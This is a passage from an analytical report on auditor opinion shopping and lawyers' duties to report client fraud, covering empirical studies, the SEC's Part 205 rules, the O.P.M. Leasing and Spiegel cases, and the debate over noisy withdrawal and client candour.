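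Their study also comes closest to counting lost warnings. Among the 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that shopping deprived investors of some warnings. Shoppers that had switched auditors were also more likely to have false accounts, but other shoppers were not.

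The study's headline figure, that 57% of the companies shopped, warrants more caution. The researchers counted a company as a shopper if it made whichever choice, keeping or switching its auditor, had the lower predicted risk of a bad opinion. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year, and that is often the lower-risk choice, so many of the 57% may never have thought about shopping.

### Changes to the accounts after a switch

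A client may want its auditor to accept a particular number more than it wants a particular opinion. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how many years a machine will last. If a company decides its machines will last longer, it charges less of their cost to each year, and its profit goes up. Honest auditors and managers can disagree about these estimates, which makes it easier for a dishonest manager to find an auditor who agrees.

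DeFond and colleagues collected the notes in which companies disclosed changes to their accounting estimates, from the three years before and after 1,809 auditor switches between 2004 and 2015. The chance that a company would choose to change an estimate in its own favour rose from 2% a year before the switch to about 4.5% after it. Changes that lowered profits, or that outsiders such as courts or tax authorities had prompted, did not become significantly more common. Those changes should have increased too if switching had simply coincided with upheaval in the business.

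Favourable changes that followed a switch of auditor were associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the chance that the company would later have to restate its profits downwards. The average chance for the whole sample was 4.8%. One of the companies, Swisher Hygiene, cut its 2011 depreciation by $1.6 million by assuming that its assets would last longer. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas in 2011.

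The published version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), reports the same pattern after dismissals. It also reports that these companies receive more letters from the SEC querying their estimates. But in the earlier version's sample, more than nine in ten of the years after a switch contained no favourable discretionary change.

DeFond and colleagues could not tell whether the new auditors knowingly went along with their clients or were fooled by them. The distinction matters more for deciding whom to punish than for early warning, because in both cases the auditor who understood the problem has left.

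### Replacing the partner instead of the firm

A client may be able to get rid of a troublesome auditor without changing audit firms. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Arthur Andersen, questioned some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen removed him from the account under pressure from Enron. Andersen remained the auditor, so Enron had no change of auditor to disclose.

In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) tested how common this is in China, where the partners in charge of an audit have to sign the report. They applied Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies succeeded in shopping for partners. Companies were more likely to succeed when they were important to the audit firm's income, and less likely when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because partners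 can be personally liable for each other's mistakes. When opinions improved after a change of partner, the incoming partner had a record of giving more clean opinions than the outgoing one.

Conditions in China favour this sort of shopping because audit firms there compete fiercely, face few lawsuits and have weak internal quality control. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully between audit firms but found no evidence that they shopped between partners. Still, if a duty to withdraw applies only to the firm, a partner who wants to resign the engagement may lose the argument inside the firm, and nobody outside will hear about it.

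### Who takes the client after a resignation

Lennox and Newton's team left resignations out of their main samples because a client that shops for a more accommodating auditor dismisses the one it has. Evidence on what clients do after their auditor resigns bears more directly on a duty to withdraw. In *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations*, Huang and Scholz (2012) found that a restatement greatly increases the odds that the auditor will resign, especially if it involves fraud or turns a profit into a loss. After a resignation, companies with relatively severe restatements were more likely to hire a smaller auditor.

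Similarly, 54% of the late auditor dismissals in Newton and colleagues' sample led to a mid-sized or small firm, compared with 33% of the early ones. *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* reports that companies with aggressive accounting also tend to move to smaller auditors and often continue the same practices afterwards.

Smaller auditors may be more accommodating because they have less reputation to lose and need the fee more. But large firms may also have refused the work. If so, premise 4 is partly true, because the client loses access to the best-known firms because of its misconduct, and outsiders can see that it has moved to a smaller auditor. However, *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* finds that investors do not fully recognise the motive behind such moves.

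A client needs only one willing firm to escape entirely. Even if a duty made every large auditor behave perfectly, the client could still hire a small one.

### Innocent explanations

Auditors are sometimes too strict. A going-concern opinion can frighten off lenders, so a healthy company that receives one has good reason to look for an auditor with better judgement. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another. These companies succeeded in avoiding going-concern opinions, but success was more common among those at low risk of bankruptcy. The successful ones tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies that had not succeeded. Most of these moves seem to have corrected bad opinions.

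That result probably doesn't extend to every change of auditor. Two offices of one firm share a name, a set of rules and the cost of losing a lawsuit, so neither gains much by being lax at the other's expense. A small independent firm competing for a new client may gain more. The bankruptcies that Choi and colleagues counted suggest that some of the opinions shoppers avoided were right.

A company can also receive a more favourable opinion after switching auditors without having shopped for one. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models a company that invites bids from its present auditor and a rival. The present auditor bids knowing how difficult the company is to audit. The rival doesn't know, so it tends to win the difficult clients by bidding too low. Companies that switch then pay less and receive more favourable reports, because the new auditor misses problems. A favourable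 report after a switch therefore doesn't by itself show that a company was opinion shopping. But the early warning can still be lost, because an auditor can fail to report a problem through ignorance as easily as through leniency.

Lennox's method also depends heavily on its statistical model. Newton and colleagues estimated the effect of switching from roughly 330 dismissals, and the correlations they publish imply that only about 40 of those companies received an adverse opinion that year. The model uses those few cases to estimate around thirty ways a switch might alter the odds of such an opinion. Some results also depend on how the researchers use the model's output. For moves between Big Four firms, they find signs of shopping when they use the model's raw scores but not when they convert the scores into probabilities.

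The model can also make an auditor look lenient when the company has in fact improved. Suppose a new finance director repairs the company's controls and hires an audit firm she has worked with before. The opinion improves because the controls have improved, but in the model this may look like an effect of the switch. Newton and colleagues account for changes of chief executive and finance director, but managers know many things about their companies that aren't recorded in any database.

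There is good evidence that some clients succeed in hiring a more accommodating auditor, because it comes from several countries and covers outcomes as different as audit opinions, estimates and later restatements. How many clients succeed is uncertain, since the evidence on that is weak.

### Attempts to stop it

The most direct countermeasure is to require the new auditor to question the previous one. Under AS 2610, a PCAOB standard, an audit firm may bid for a client but may not accept the work until it has done so and considered the answers. It must ask about management's integrity, disagreements over accounting or audit procedures, and anything the previous auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts or weak controls. It must also ask why the previous auditor thinks the client switched firms. The previous auditor should answer promptly and fully. If it limits its answer,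 for instance because it expects a lawsuit, it must say so.

The new auditor needs the client's permission to talk to its predecessor. If the client refuses, the new auditor must ask why and consider what the refusal implies, but it may still take the job, as it may after hearing something alarming. Successors do seem to pay attention to bad news, since Lei and colleagues found that they charge more after a disclosed disagreement. But the higher fee only compensates the auditor for the risk and doesn't protect anyone else.

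These conversations are private, so their effect is hard to measure. Some clients probably fail to find a large auditor because of what their old one said. However, American auditors have had a duty of this kind since the 1970s, so all the American evidence of shopping comes from a period when the duty was in force.

American companies must also disclose whether they consulted the new auditor about an accounting question before hiring it. DeFond and colleagues point out that this is difficult to enforce, because both parties would rather keep the consultation quiet. A company may not even need to consult the auditor, since it can look up how the firm has treated other clients. DeFond and colleagues found that companies tended to move to auditors whose existing clients more often changed estimates in their own favour.

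Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, provide some resistance. Lennox found that they were less likely to approve dismissals that looked like shopping. But the dismissals he studied went ahead anyway, and independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved. They may have resigned in protest or lost their seats for objecting, but either way the company lost the people most likely to object next time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later gave these committees direct responsibility for hiring and firing auditors, and Newton and colleagues still found shopping afterwards. Strong corporate governance does seem to help. The 2025 study by DeFond and colleagues found that it and a high-quality successor both make it harder to shop for lenient estimates.

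From 2000, South Korea required many listed companies to keep an auditor for three years at a time. From 2006, it also required them to change firms after two such terms, but it later dropped this second rule. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) describes an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which found that compulsory retention reduced shopping for accommodating auditors compared with free choice, while compulsory rotation increased it. The 2025 study compares companies under the same rule. Among those that had to keep their auditor, the ones that would have wanted to keep it anyway received more clean opinions and had more irregularities in their accounts. They were also more likely to reappoint the auditor once they were free to choose. The study found no such advantage under compulsory rotation.

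Both findings can be true, because a fixed term protects both auditors who are willing to object and existing cosy relationships. A fixed term would work poorly alongside a duty to resign, because the auditor's resignation would give the client the vacancy that the term was meant to prevent.

A simpler reform would stop the client from controlling what the successor hears. British law already requires a departing auditor to give its successor the relevant information it holds about the audit. Legislators could go further and require the departing auditor to send the same information to the regulator at the same time, whether it resigned or the client dismissed it. The client could still hire a more accommodating firm, but the regulator would know what that firm had been told before it accepted the job.

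## Lawyers: reporting up the ladder and noisy withdrawal

Lawyers owe their clients a stricter duty of confidentiality than auditors do. In 1980 that duty kept a New York law firm from warning its successor about a client that had confessed to fraud. Since 2003, lawyers for US public companies have had to report suspected violations inside the company, but they still have no duty to tell the SEC.

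### O.P.M. Leasing

O.P.M. Leasing Services leased out computers and ran almost entirely on borrowed money. Its initials stood for "other people's money", according to Quimbee's *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*. Its founder, Mordecai Weissman, and his brother-in-law, Myron Goodman, used fraud to make the company look successful as its losses grew. Taylor's *Ethics and The Law* reports that they later pleaded guilty to defrauding banks and other lenders of more than $210 million, and that a judge sentenced Goodman to 12 years in prison and Weissman to 10.

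The law firm Singer Hutner had been O.P.M.'s outside general counsel since 1971. It closed dozens of fraudulent financings and received about $7.9 million in fees. In June 1980, Goodman confessed some of his past frauds to one of its partners. The firm hired lawyers to advise it on its ethical duties, but it went on closing fraudulent financings without checking the facts behind them. According to Taylor, Goodman repeatedly promised Singer Hutner's lawyers over the years, sometimes in tears, that his wrongdoing had ended.

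Singer Hutner voted to resign in September and stopped representing O.P.M. in December. It misleadingly described the resignation as a mutual decision. Its ethics advisers had said it could not ethically warn the next law firm that Goodman might use that firm in the same way. The successor then unwittingly helped close six more fraudulent financings. The $210 million covers the whole fraud, so it does not show how much lenders lost on those six.

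A warning in September would have come too late for most of the lenders, but it might have prevented the last six deals. A warning in June might also have prevented the deals Singer Hutner closed over the summer. It is less clear that a legal duty would have produced either warning. Quimbee reports that substantial evidence suggested one of the firm's partners had knowingly joined the fraud. Telling the lenders would also have invited them to sue.

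Even after O.P.M. went bankrupt in 1981, the lawyers did not simply hand over what they knew to the trustee in charge of the company. A bankruptcy judge ordered the firm to do so in confidence, and Goodman and Weissman appealed against the order (Weinfeld, 1981, *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*).

### The bar's own rules

The advice to Singer Hutner matched the American Bar Association's position at the time. The association writes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Its model code once required lawyers to disclose a client's fraud if the client had used their services to commit it and refused to put it right. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) reports that the association replaced that duty in 1974 with a duty to keep the fraud confidential. The association rejected proposals to permit disclosure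 in 1983 and again in August 2001, a few months before Enron's frauds came to light.

Most states had not followed the association this far. By 2002 they allowed lawyers to disclose client fraud in some circumstances, but they rarely punished lawyers who helped a client commit it. Cramton and colleagues, all law professors, knew of only a few cases in which a state bar had disciplined a securities lawyer at a big firm before a court had convicted the lawyer of a crime.

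The association changed its position in August 2003, after Congress had ordered the SEC to write its own rules for lawyers. Its delegates voted 218 to 201 to amend Rule 1.6 so that a lawyer may reveal a client's crime or fraud to prevent or repair substantial financial injury. The injury must be reasonably certain, and the client must have used the lawyer's services to further the crime or fraud.

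The delegates also amended Rule 1.13, on lawyers for organisations, to make clear that a lawyer must take a violation to the organisation's highest authority if lower officers do not deal with it. A lawyer who is fired or withdraws because of such a report must make sure the highest authority knows about the departure. If that authority fails to address a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose it to outsiders to protect the organisation from substantial injury, even if the lawyer's services played no part in the violation.

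Under rules like these, Singer Hutner could have warned the lenders but would not have had to. Permission to speak is least useful when the lawyers themselves closed fraudulent deals, because what they disclose can be used against them in court. They may still speak to limit their liability for later losses.

Cramton and colleagues attribute the association's change of mind partly to its wish to keep the SEC and the rest of the federal government away from lawyers. If they are right, the threat of a federal duty to report helped lawyers gain permission to report.

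### How Part 205 works

The SEC had tried to set a reporting standard once before, in the 1981 case of William Carter and Charles Johnson, two lawyers who had not corrected their client's misleading statements about its earnings. It did not punish them, because professional standards at the time were unclear. But it announced that in future, a lawyer who learned of a client's substantial and continuing failure to make required disclosures would have to take prompt steps to end it, which might include going to the board.

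The bar strongly objected, and the SEC made little use of the standard. By 1988 the SEC was explaining that it generally disciplined lawyers only after their conduct had led a court or agency to find a violation (SEC, *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*, 2002). In July 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ordered the SEC to require lawyers to report up the ladder.

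The resulting rules, Part 205, took effect on August 5, 2003. They apply to in-house and outside lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC or advise it on documents that they know will go there. The procedure has five steps:

1. The lawyer becomes aware of evidence of a material violation.
2. The lawyer reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. A lawyer who reasonably believes this would be futile can go directly to step 4.
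3. The lawyer waits a reasonable time for an appropriate response.
4. If none comes, the lawyer reports to the board's audit committee. If there isn't one, the report goes to another committee of independent directors or, failing that, to the full board.
5. The lawyer may tell the SEC in certain circumstances, but never has to.

A "material violation" is a material breach of US securities law or of fiduciary duty (such as a director's duty of loyalty to the company), or a similar violation. The SEC's final rule, *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), requires evidence of a violation to be credible and so strong that a careful and capable lawyer in the same position would be unreasonable not to conclude that a violation is "reasonably likely".

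The SEC explained that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but can mean less than an even chance. The rule's double negative raises this threshold, because a lawyer must report only if it would be unreasonable not to conclude that fraud is reasonably likely. Suppose 100 prudent lawyers read the same emails, and 70 conclude that it is while 30 disagree for sensible reasons. A lawyer who sides with the 30 is not being unreasonable and so has no duty to report. The evidence must leave almost no room for sensible disagreement before the duty arises.

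Cramton and colleagues called the double negative troublesome and the phrase "reasonably likely" ambiguous. They stressed the first trigger because the board may never hear of the problem if the lawyer never makes the first report. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented on the proposal wanted the opposite change, a duty that applied only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation. Under that test, a lawyer could avoid the duty by not thinking carefully about the evidence.

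### What counts as an appropriate response

Two of the three ways a company can satisfy the lawyer are to give the lawyer good reason to believe that there was no violation, or to take suitable steps to stop the violation, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The SEC made clear that the chief legal officer's word alone is not enough, since otherwise a company could answer every report with a bare denial.

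The third way is to have a lawyer review the evidence, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee. The response is appropriate if the company then substantially carries out the reviewer's recommendations, or if the reviewer advises that a lawyer could properly assert a "colorable defense" in an investigation or lawsuit about the matter. A colorable defense is roughly an argument that a lawyer could make in good faith, even if it would probably lose.

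That option gives the company a lawful form of opinion shopping. If one lawyer reports probable fraud, the board can approve a second lawyer who finds an arguable defence, and the first may then have nothing more to report. The SEC required the board's consent so that a chief legal officer could not arrange this alone, but that does not help if the directors want the same answer as the officer. Cramton and colleagues objected that the SEC had misapplied a standard suited to litigation to legal advice. A defendant is entitled to a lawyer who makes the best available argument, but a company deciding whether to publish its accounts needs to know whether they are true.

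A company can also set up a qualified legal compliance committee, made up of independent directors, to receive and investigate lawyers' reports. A lawyer who reports to it has done everything the rule requires. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2024) estimates that about 346 of the 11,484 companies and investment funds under the rule, or 3%, have set one up or will do so.

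### When a lawyer may tell the SEC

Part 205 allows a lawyer to give the SEC confidential information to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. A lawyer may also do so to repair such an injury if the company used the lawyer's services to cause it. The first permission is broader than the bar's Rule 1.6, because the injury need only be likely and the lawyer need not have been involved.

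A lawyer who relied on the SEC's permission to disclose still took a professional risk. *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* (Moser and Keller, 2004) reports that the Washington State Bar Association warned its members not to make disclosures that the SEC allowed but the state's own rules prohibited. The SEC's general counsel replied in a public letter that the federal rule prevailed. Courts had not settled the question when the paper was written, so a lawyer who went to the SEC in good faith could not be sure of keeping a state licence. That uncertainty would have given lawyers already reluctant to report a client a respectable reason to stay silent.

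### The proposals for noisy withdrawal

The SEC's original proposal, from November 2002, went further. It would have required an outside lawyer to withdraw if the company did not respond appropriately and the lawyer reasonably believed that a violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury. The lawyer would have had to tell the SEC of the withdrawal within one business day, citing "professional considerations". The lawyer would also have had to disown any document sent to the SEC that the lawyer had helped prepare and that the violation had tainted.

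These steps would have been optional for the lawyer if the violation was over and had no continuing effect. A lawyer who believed the company had fired him or her for reporting could also have told the SEC.

The SEC received 167 timely comment letters on its proposal. Many were about noisy withdrawal, and the bar was overwhelmingly against it, although a group of about forty law professors supported it. In January 2003 the SEC put off the decision and asked for more comments. It also proposed an alternative, under which the company would report the lawyer's departure. The SEC said the circumstances for withdrawal were narrower under this version, because the lawyer would have to conclude there was substantial evidence of a violation.

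| | Rule adopted in 2003 | 2002 proposal | 2003 alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting up | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside lawyer's withdrawal, if the company does not respond | Not required | Required | Required |
| Who must tell the SEC | Nobody, though the lawyer may | The lawyer, within one business day | The company, within two business days of the lawyer's notice |
| In-house lawyer | Need not leave | Disowns tainted documents but need not resign | Stops work on the matter and notifies the company in writing |

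The SEC adopted neither version of noisy withdrawal. In December 2024, it asked to renew the rule's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act "without change" and still described the lawyer's duty as "up-the-ladder" reporting.

The alternative had the same weakness as disclosures of auditor changes, because the company would have written the public account of why its lawyer left. But investors would have learned more from this notice than from an ordinary change of auditor, since a company would have filed it only when its lawyer had complained of a violation and received no adequate answer, and not after routine resignations.

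### The Spiegel case

Supporters of noisy withdrawal soon had an example in Spiegel, an American retailer that ran a mail-order business and the Eddie Bauer clothing chain. Spiegel had tried to raise sales by giving easy credit to customers who could not afford it. In early 2002 its auditor, KPMG, expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business. Spiegel then withheld its 2001 annual report, which would have made KPMG's opinion public, and several quarterly reports. It had already filed for bankruptcy when the SEC accused it in March 2003 of fraud for concealing the opinion. Spiegel settled part of the case without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

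As part of the settlement, the court appointed an examiner, Stephen Crimmins, whose report Cramton and colleagues use as their main case. Spiegel waived its legal privilege on several matters, so Crimmins could see what its lawyers had advised. He found that the law firm Kirkland & Ellis had plainly told Spiegel it was breaking the law by not filing. The firm had warned management and the top directors that the SEC might act.

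The warning reached Spiegel's executive committee, which had the power to act on it. At a meeting in Hamburg, the committee overruled Kirkland, KPMG and Spiegel's own management and ordered the company not to file. The committee consisted of Michael Otto, whose family controlled all of Spiegel's voting shares, and an executive from another of his companies. A partner at another law firm, White & Case, had strongly challenged Kirkland's advice. White & Case maintained that its client was Otto's company rather than Spiegel.

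Kirkland stayed on and for months prepared notices in which Spiegel told the SEC that it could not issue its accounts because it was in default on its loans and negotiating with its banks. Crimmins concluded that the notices were materially misleading and that Kirkland knew Spiegel was really withholding the accounts to avoid publishing KPMG's doubts and other bad news. Jack Levin, a partner who spoke for Kirkland, replied that Spiegel had disclosed all the underlying facts. He also pointed out that no rule required a lawyer to resign when a client ignored advice.

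Part 205 was not yet in force, but its reporting steps would probably have changed little, because the company's controlling owner already knew of the violation and had chosen to continue it. A noisy withdrawal rule would have required Kirkland to leave and alert the SEC. Cramton and colleagues argue that the case shows why the SEC should adopt one.

Spiegel's overdue annual report had already given the SEC one warning, but the SEC did not know the true reason for the delay. A notice citing "professional considerations" would not have explained it. However, Kirkland would also have had to disown any misleading notices it had helped to prepare, so the SEC would have known which explanation to question. The SEC might then have acted months earlier. It is less certain that this would have saved investors much money, since Spiegel was already in serious trouble when it missed its deadline.

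### The dispute over noisy withdrawal

Moser and Keller, both practising lawyers, argued against noisy withdrawal. Moser had chaired the American Bar Association's task force on Section 307. They supported reporting up and thought lawyers should be allowed to report out in serious cases, but they opposed forced withdrawal because they feared it would turn lawyers from trusted counsellors into informers.

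Their disagreement with Cramton and colleagues is narrower than this sounds. They gave the example of a client that uses its lawyers to obtain bank loans secured on fake equipment leases, much as O.P.M. did. They wrote that a lawyer who knows this and carries on is breaking ethical rules and perhaps committing a crime. Both sides would have told Singer Hutner to stop. They disagree about what other lawyers should have to do, and whether anyone outside should be told.

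*Whether lawyers see the misconduct (premise 1).* A lawyer has no general duty to audit a client's affairs, and may know only what the client chooses to explain. The law professors Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen, whom Moser and Keller cite, argued that Section 307 would have made little difference at Enron. The directors already knew about many of the risky transactions, and nobody had shown that the lawyers had evidence of fraud. Fisch and Rosen expected that lawyers in similar cases would either lack credible evidence or be involved in the fraud themselves. Moser and Keller added that forced withdrawal could lead some lawyers to avoid asking questions whose answers might oblige them to leave.

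*Whether the duty makes them report (premise 2).* The SEC's 2002 proposal would have given lawyers a strong reason to find a company's response adequate, because they would have lost the client if they found it inadequate. Auditors face the same temptation under Section 10A. Moser and Keller feared the opposite mistake, that lawyers worried about their own liability would resign too early over questions on which reasonable people disagree. The SEC had already warned in Carter and Johnson's case that premature resignation usually helps neither the client nor the enforcement of the law. Both mistakes are plausible. A small firm that depends on one client, as Singer Hutner may have, would be more likely to stay too long, while a large firm with many clients and a reputation to protect might leave too soon.

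*Whether the departure informs outsiders (premise 3).* Singer Hutner misled outsiders by calling its resignation a mutual decision. A required notice to the SEC would prevent that. Moser and Keller objected that the notice could do great harm when the lawyer was wrong. Suppose a company expects to lose a major customer. Its lawyer thinks the company must disclose this at once, but the independent directors hope to keep or replace the customer and believe that early disclosure would do irreparable damage. The directors might publish damaging information that the law did not require, to avoid the lawyer's departure, an SEC investigation and a shareholder lawsuit.

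That objection is strongest against the 2003 alternative, which would have made the notice public. The 2002 version would have sent it to the SEC, which could have made inquiries before investors heard anything. The example also assumes that the directors are right. If the law did require disclosure, investors were buying shares without information they were entitled to, and the lawyer's insistence would have protected them.

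*Whether the client can hire someone else (premise 4).* O.P.M. replaced its lawyers and continued the fraud. Spiegel's owners did not have to replace Kirkland, because a lawyer who disagreed with Kirkland was already advising Otto's company. Noisy withdrawal would not stop a client from finding another lawyer, but the SEC would know that the first lawyer had left, whatever the second one said.

*Whether the client goes on confiding in its lawyer (premise 5).* The bar's central objection was that clients would confide less, a prediction that surveys of clients and lawyers can partly test. Moser and Keller conceded that noisy withdrawal might help in the rare cases where it applied, but thought its existence would make clients in all other cases reluctant to confide in their lawyers. Cramton and colleagues point out, however, that almost every state's ethics rules already allowed noisy withdrawal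 before the SEC proposed to require it. A well-informed client therefore already ran some risk in confiding in its lawyer. The proposal would have raised that risk by turning permission into a duty, so any drop in confiding should depend on how much clients had relied on their lawyers choosing to stay silent.

*Whether the SEC would act in time (premise 6).* A noisy withdrawal gives the SEC much less information than an auditor's report under Section 10A, because the lawyer keeps the client's secrets. The SEC would learn that a lawyer had left for professional reasons and perhaps which documents to distrust. It would have to find the facts itself, possibly from a company that refused to waive its legal privilege. The notices would probably be few and precise enough to justify an investigation, but investigating would take time.

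O.P.M. and Spiegel are good evidence for notice on premises 3 and 4, since in both a law firm's knowledge stayed hidden while the client carried on. They are weaker evidence on premise 2, because each firm had a strong interest in believing it could properly keep representing the client, and a rule that relied on the firm's own judgement of the client's response would have left it room to stay.

### Enforcement and other evidence

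The SEC's first case against a lawyer for failing to report up was a 2004 settlement with John Isselmann, a company's general counsel. Isselmann had reported wrongdoing inside the company, but SEC staff thought he had done it too late. The conduct was in December 2002, before the SEC adopted Part 205, so the SEC relied on older law, according to *SEC Brings First “Up-The-Ladder” Case* (2004). The case showed lawyers that the SEC could act against them for reporting late, but it did not test the meaning of Part 205. In January 2005, Law Journal Newsletters (2005) still found much ambiguity in how the SEC planned to enforce the rule.

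The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2020) rules out private lawsuits under Part 205, so only the SEC can enforce it. An investor who loses money because a lawyer kept quiet cannot sue the lawyer for breaking this rule. That protects lawyers who make honest mistakes, but it also makes the duty's strength depend on the SEC's willingness to bring cases.

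The total number of lawyers disciplined is weak evidence of that willingness. Sasser, Karr and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics Issues for SEC Practitioners*, divide the SEC's disciplinary proceedings into those that follow an enforcement action, immediate suspensions, and original investigations by its general counsel's office. Many of the lawyers the SEC has pursued since 2002 had taken part directly in financial fraud, which was already illegal before Part 205. To judge the effect of the reporting duty, one would need to count the lawyers the SEC punished for knowing about a violation and failing to report it up the ladder.

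Even a complete count of punishments would not show how many lawyers obey the rule. The SEC can count the Section 10A reports it receives, about five a year, but it receives nothing when a lawyer reports up the ladder. It originally proposed requiring lawyers and companies to document these reports and the responses, but dropped that requirement from the final rule. Some reports may therefore leave no written record even inside the company, and legal privilege can keep outsiders from seeing the others.

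The SEC does not try to estimate the number. Its 2024 notice treats reporting within the company as something good lawyers do anyway, so the SEC leaves that work out of its estimate of the rule's burden. It adds that the estimate does not come from a representative survey. Cramton and colleagues found that many lawyers had misread the bar's old Rule 1.13 as letting them choose how to respond, including by doing nothing. A clear duty could have made a large difference for those lawyers, whereas Part 205 would have changed very little if lawyers had always reported up.

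Less than a year after the new duty took effect, Moser and Keller wrote that people recognised some clear benefits from it. Those benefits may have been real, but outsiders had little way to check. Comparing companies' restatements before and after August 2003 would not isolate the duty's effect, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed the rules for auditors, audit committees and internal controls. A study would need to find companies whose lawyers came under the new duty while everything else stayed the same.

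The documented cases are also a biased sample. The public learned what O.P.M.'s and Spiegel's lawyers knew only after both companies had collapsed and outsiders had gained access to confidential information. A lawyer who persuades a board to correct its accounts before publishing them may prevent a scandal, and then no examiner investigates what the lawyer said.

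## Whether reporting duties make clients share less

Lawyers who opposed noisy withdrawal predicted that clients would confide in them less. If they are right, a reporting duty reduces what intermediaries learn and can therefore report, which weakens premise 5 of the early-warning argument. The prediction is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is people's guesses about what they or others would do.

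### Three kinds of reduced sharing

The objection covers three changes in behaviour that have different causes:

- *The client withholds facts.* Managers answer only the question asked, leave the lawyer out of a meeting or narrow the scope of an audit.
- *Employees become afraid to talk.* The company may still grant full access on paper, but an engineer who knows about a problem no longer feels safe mentioning it.
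- *The intermediary avoids knowledge.* An auditor or lawyer who would have to act on a fact has a reason not to ask about it, or not to write it down.

The remedy also depends on why an auditor lacks information. A legal right to documents helps when managers withhold them, but it does little for an engineer who needs protection from dismissal. Neither measure helps when the auditor would rather not look. In that case, somebody has to inspect the auditor's own work.

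Moser and Keller report that some critics objected even to Part 205's duty to report inside the company, because it covers violations unrelated to the work the lawyer was hired for. An employee who talks to a lawyer about a bond issue might mention something unrelated and set off a report, so cautious employees would say less. The American Bar Association wanted the SEC to limit the duty to information related to the lawyer's work for the company.

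Edward Fleischman, a former SEC commissioner, and other securities lawyers argued in a letter to the SEC that noisy withdrawal would make lawyers less willing to give independent advice on novel questions where the SEC might disagree with them. Clients could then get worse advice even if they were perfectly open with their lawyers.

### Does confidentiality produce candour?

The case for keeping a professional's knowledge confidential has five steps:

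1. The professional needs facts that only the client can supply.
2. The client knows roughly what the professional must keep secret, and takes this into account.
3. Fear of disclosure is what would otherwise keep the client quiet.
4. A professional who hears the facts can often persuade the client to obey the law.
5. This prevents more harm than the professional's silence causes when persuasion fails.

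Step 1 is more convincing for lawyers than for auditors, who can check much of what a client tells them against invoices and bank records. Step 2 is probably true of large companies, whose own lawyers know the rules, but less so of ordinary clients.

Step 3 is doubtful for the clients who matter most. Myron Goodman of O.P.M. lied to Singer Hutner for years, although the firm took its duty of confidentiality so seriously that it later refused to warn the firm that replaced it. Even with a promise of secrecy, a person running a fraud has reason to lie to a lawyer, because an honest lawyer would refuse to close the deals. Confidentiality is more likely to affect a manager who suspects that something is wrong and wants advice before deciding what to do.

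Goodman eventually confessed some of his frauds, but step 4 still failed because the frauds continued. Spiegel's lawyers also gave correct advice, but the company's owner overruled it. However, these cases are known because they ended badly, and clients who followed their lawyers' advice and obeyed the law left nothing for an examiner to find.

Clients who need a service have to share some information to get it, which is the usual reply to the concern that reporting duties make them share less. An auditor, for example, can refuse to sign the accounts if it does not get the documents it asks for. But this gives the client no reason to volunteer facts the auditor doesn't know to ask about. The reply is weaker for lawyers, because a client can get an opinion based on half the facts, and weaker still for an AI evaluator that a developer invites in and can do without.

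A reporting duty may be worthwhile even if clients do share less. In an invented example, an audit firm's clients have 100 serious problems. Without the duty, the auditor learns of 60 and persuades clients to fix half of them, so 30 get fixed. With the duty, 80% of the problems the auditor learns of get fixed, either by clients who want to avoid a report or by a regulator who receives one. The auditor then needs to learn of only 38 problems, over a third fewer, for more to get fixed than before.

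In general, if a share *e*₀ of known problems gets fixed without the duty and a larger share *e*₁ with it, the duty still helps as long as the auditor's knowledge falls by less than

1 − *e*₀/*e*₁.

If quiet persuasion worked 75% of the time, a fall in candour of just over 6% would cancel the benefit. So the answer depends heavily on how often private advice succeeds, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe. The more often people think lawyers persuade their clients, the more a small loss of candour will worry them. The calculation leaves out the value of advice to clients who have done nothing wrong, and including it would make a loss of candour more harmful.

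### Surveys of lawyers and clients

Law professor Fred Zacharias surveyed lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, for *Rethinking Confidentiality* (1989). About half of the clients predicted that they would withhold something if lawyers owed them no confidentiality, but only about 15% predicted this if the lawyer promised confidentiality with exceptions for certain important information. About three in ten said they had told a lawyer something they would have withheld without a guarantee of secrecy. Many of the lawyers did not routinely explain confidentiality to their clients, which casts doubt on step 2.

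The 15% figure is more relevant because a reporting duty creates an exception to confidentiality and leaves the rest in place. It falls between the smaller loss in the example above, which a duty could easily withstand, and the larger one, which would cancel the duty's benefit. The survey would therefore not settle the argument even if it were exactly right. The share of important facts withheld could also be higher than 15%, because the clients who would hold back may be the ones with something to report.

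The survey was also small, and its respondents, all from one county, were answering a hypothetical question. Someone who urgently needs a lawyer may disclose more than they expected to. A company with legal staff may be more calculating than the people Zacharias surveyed, and may already have decided which facts never to share with outside lawyers.

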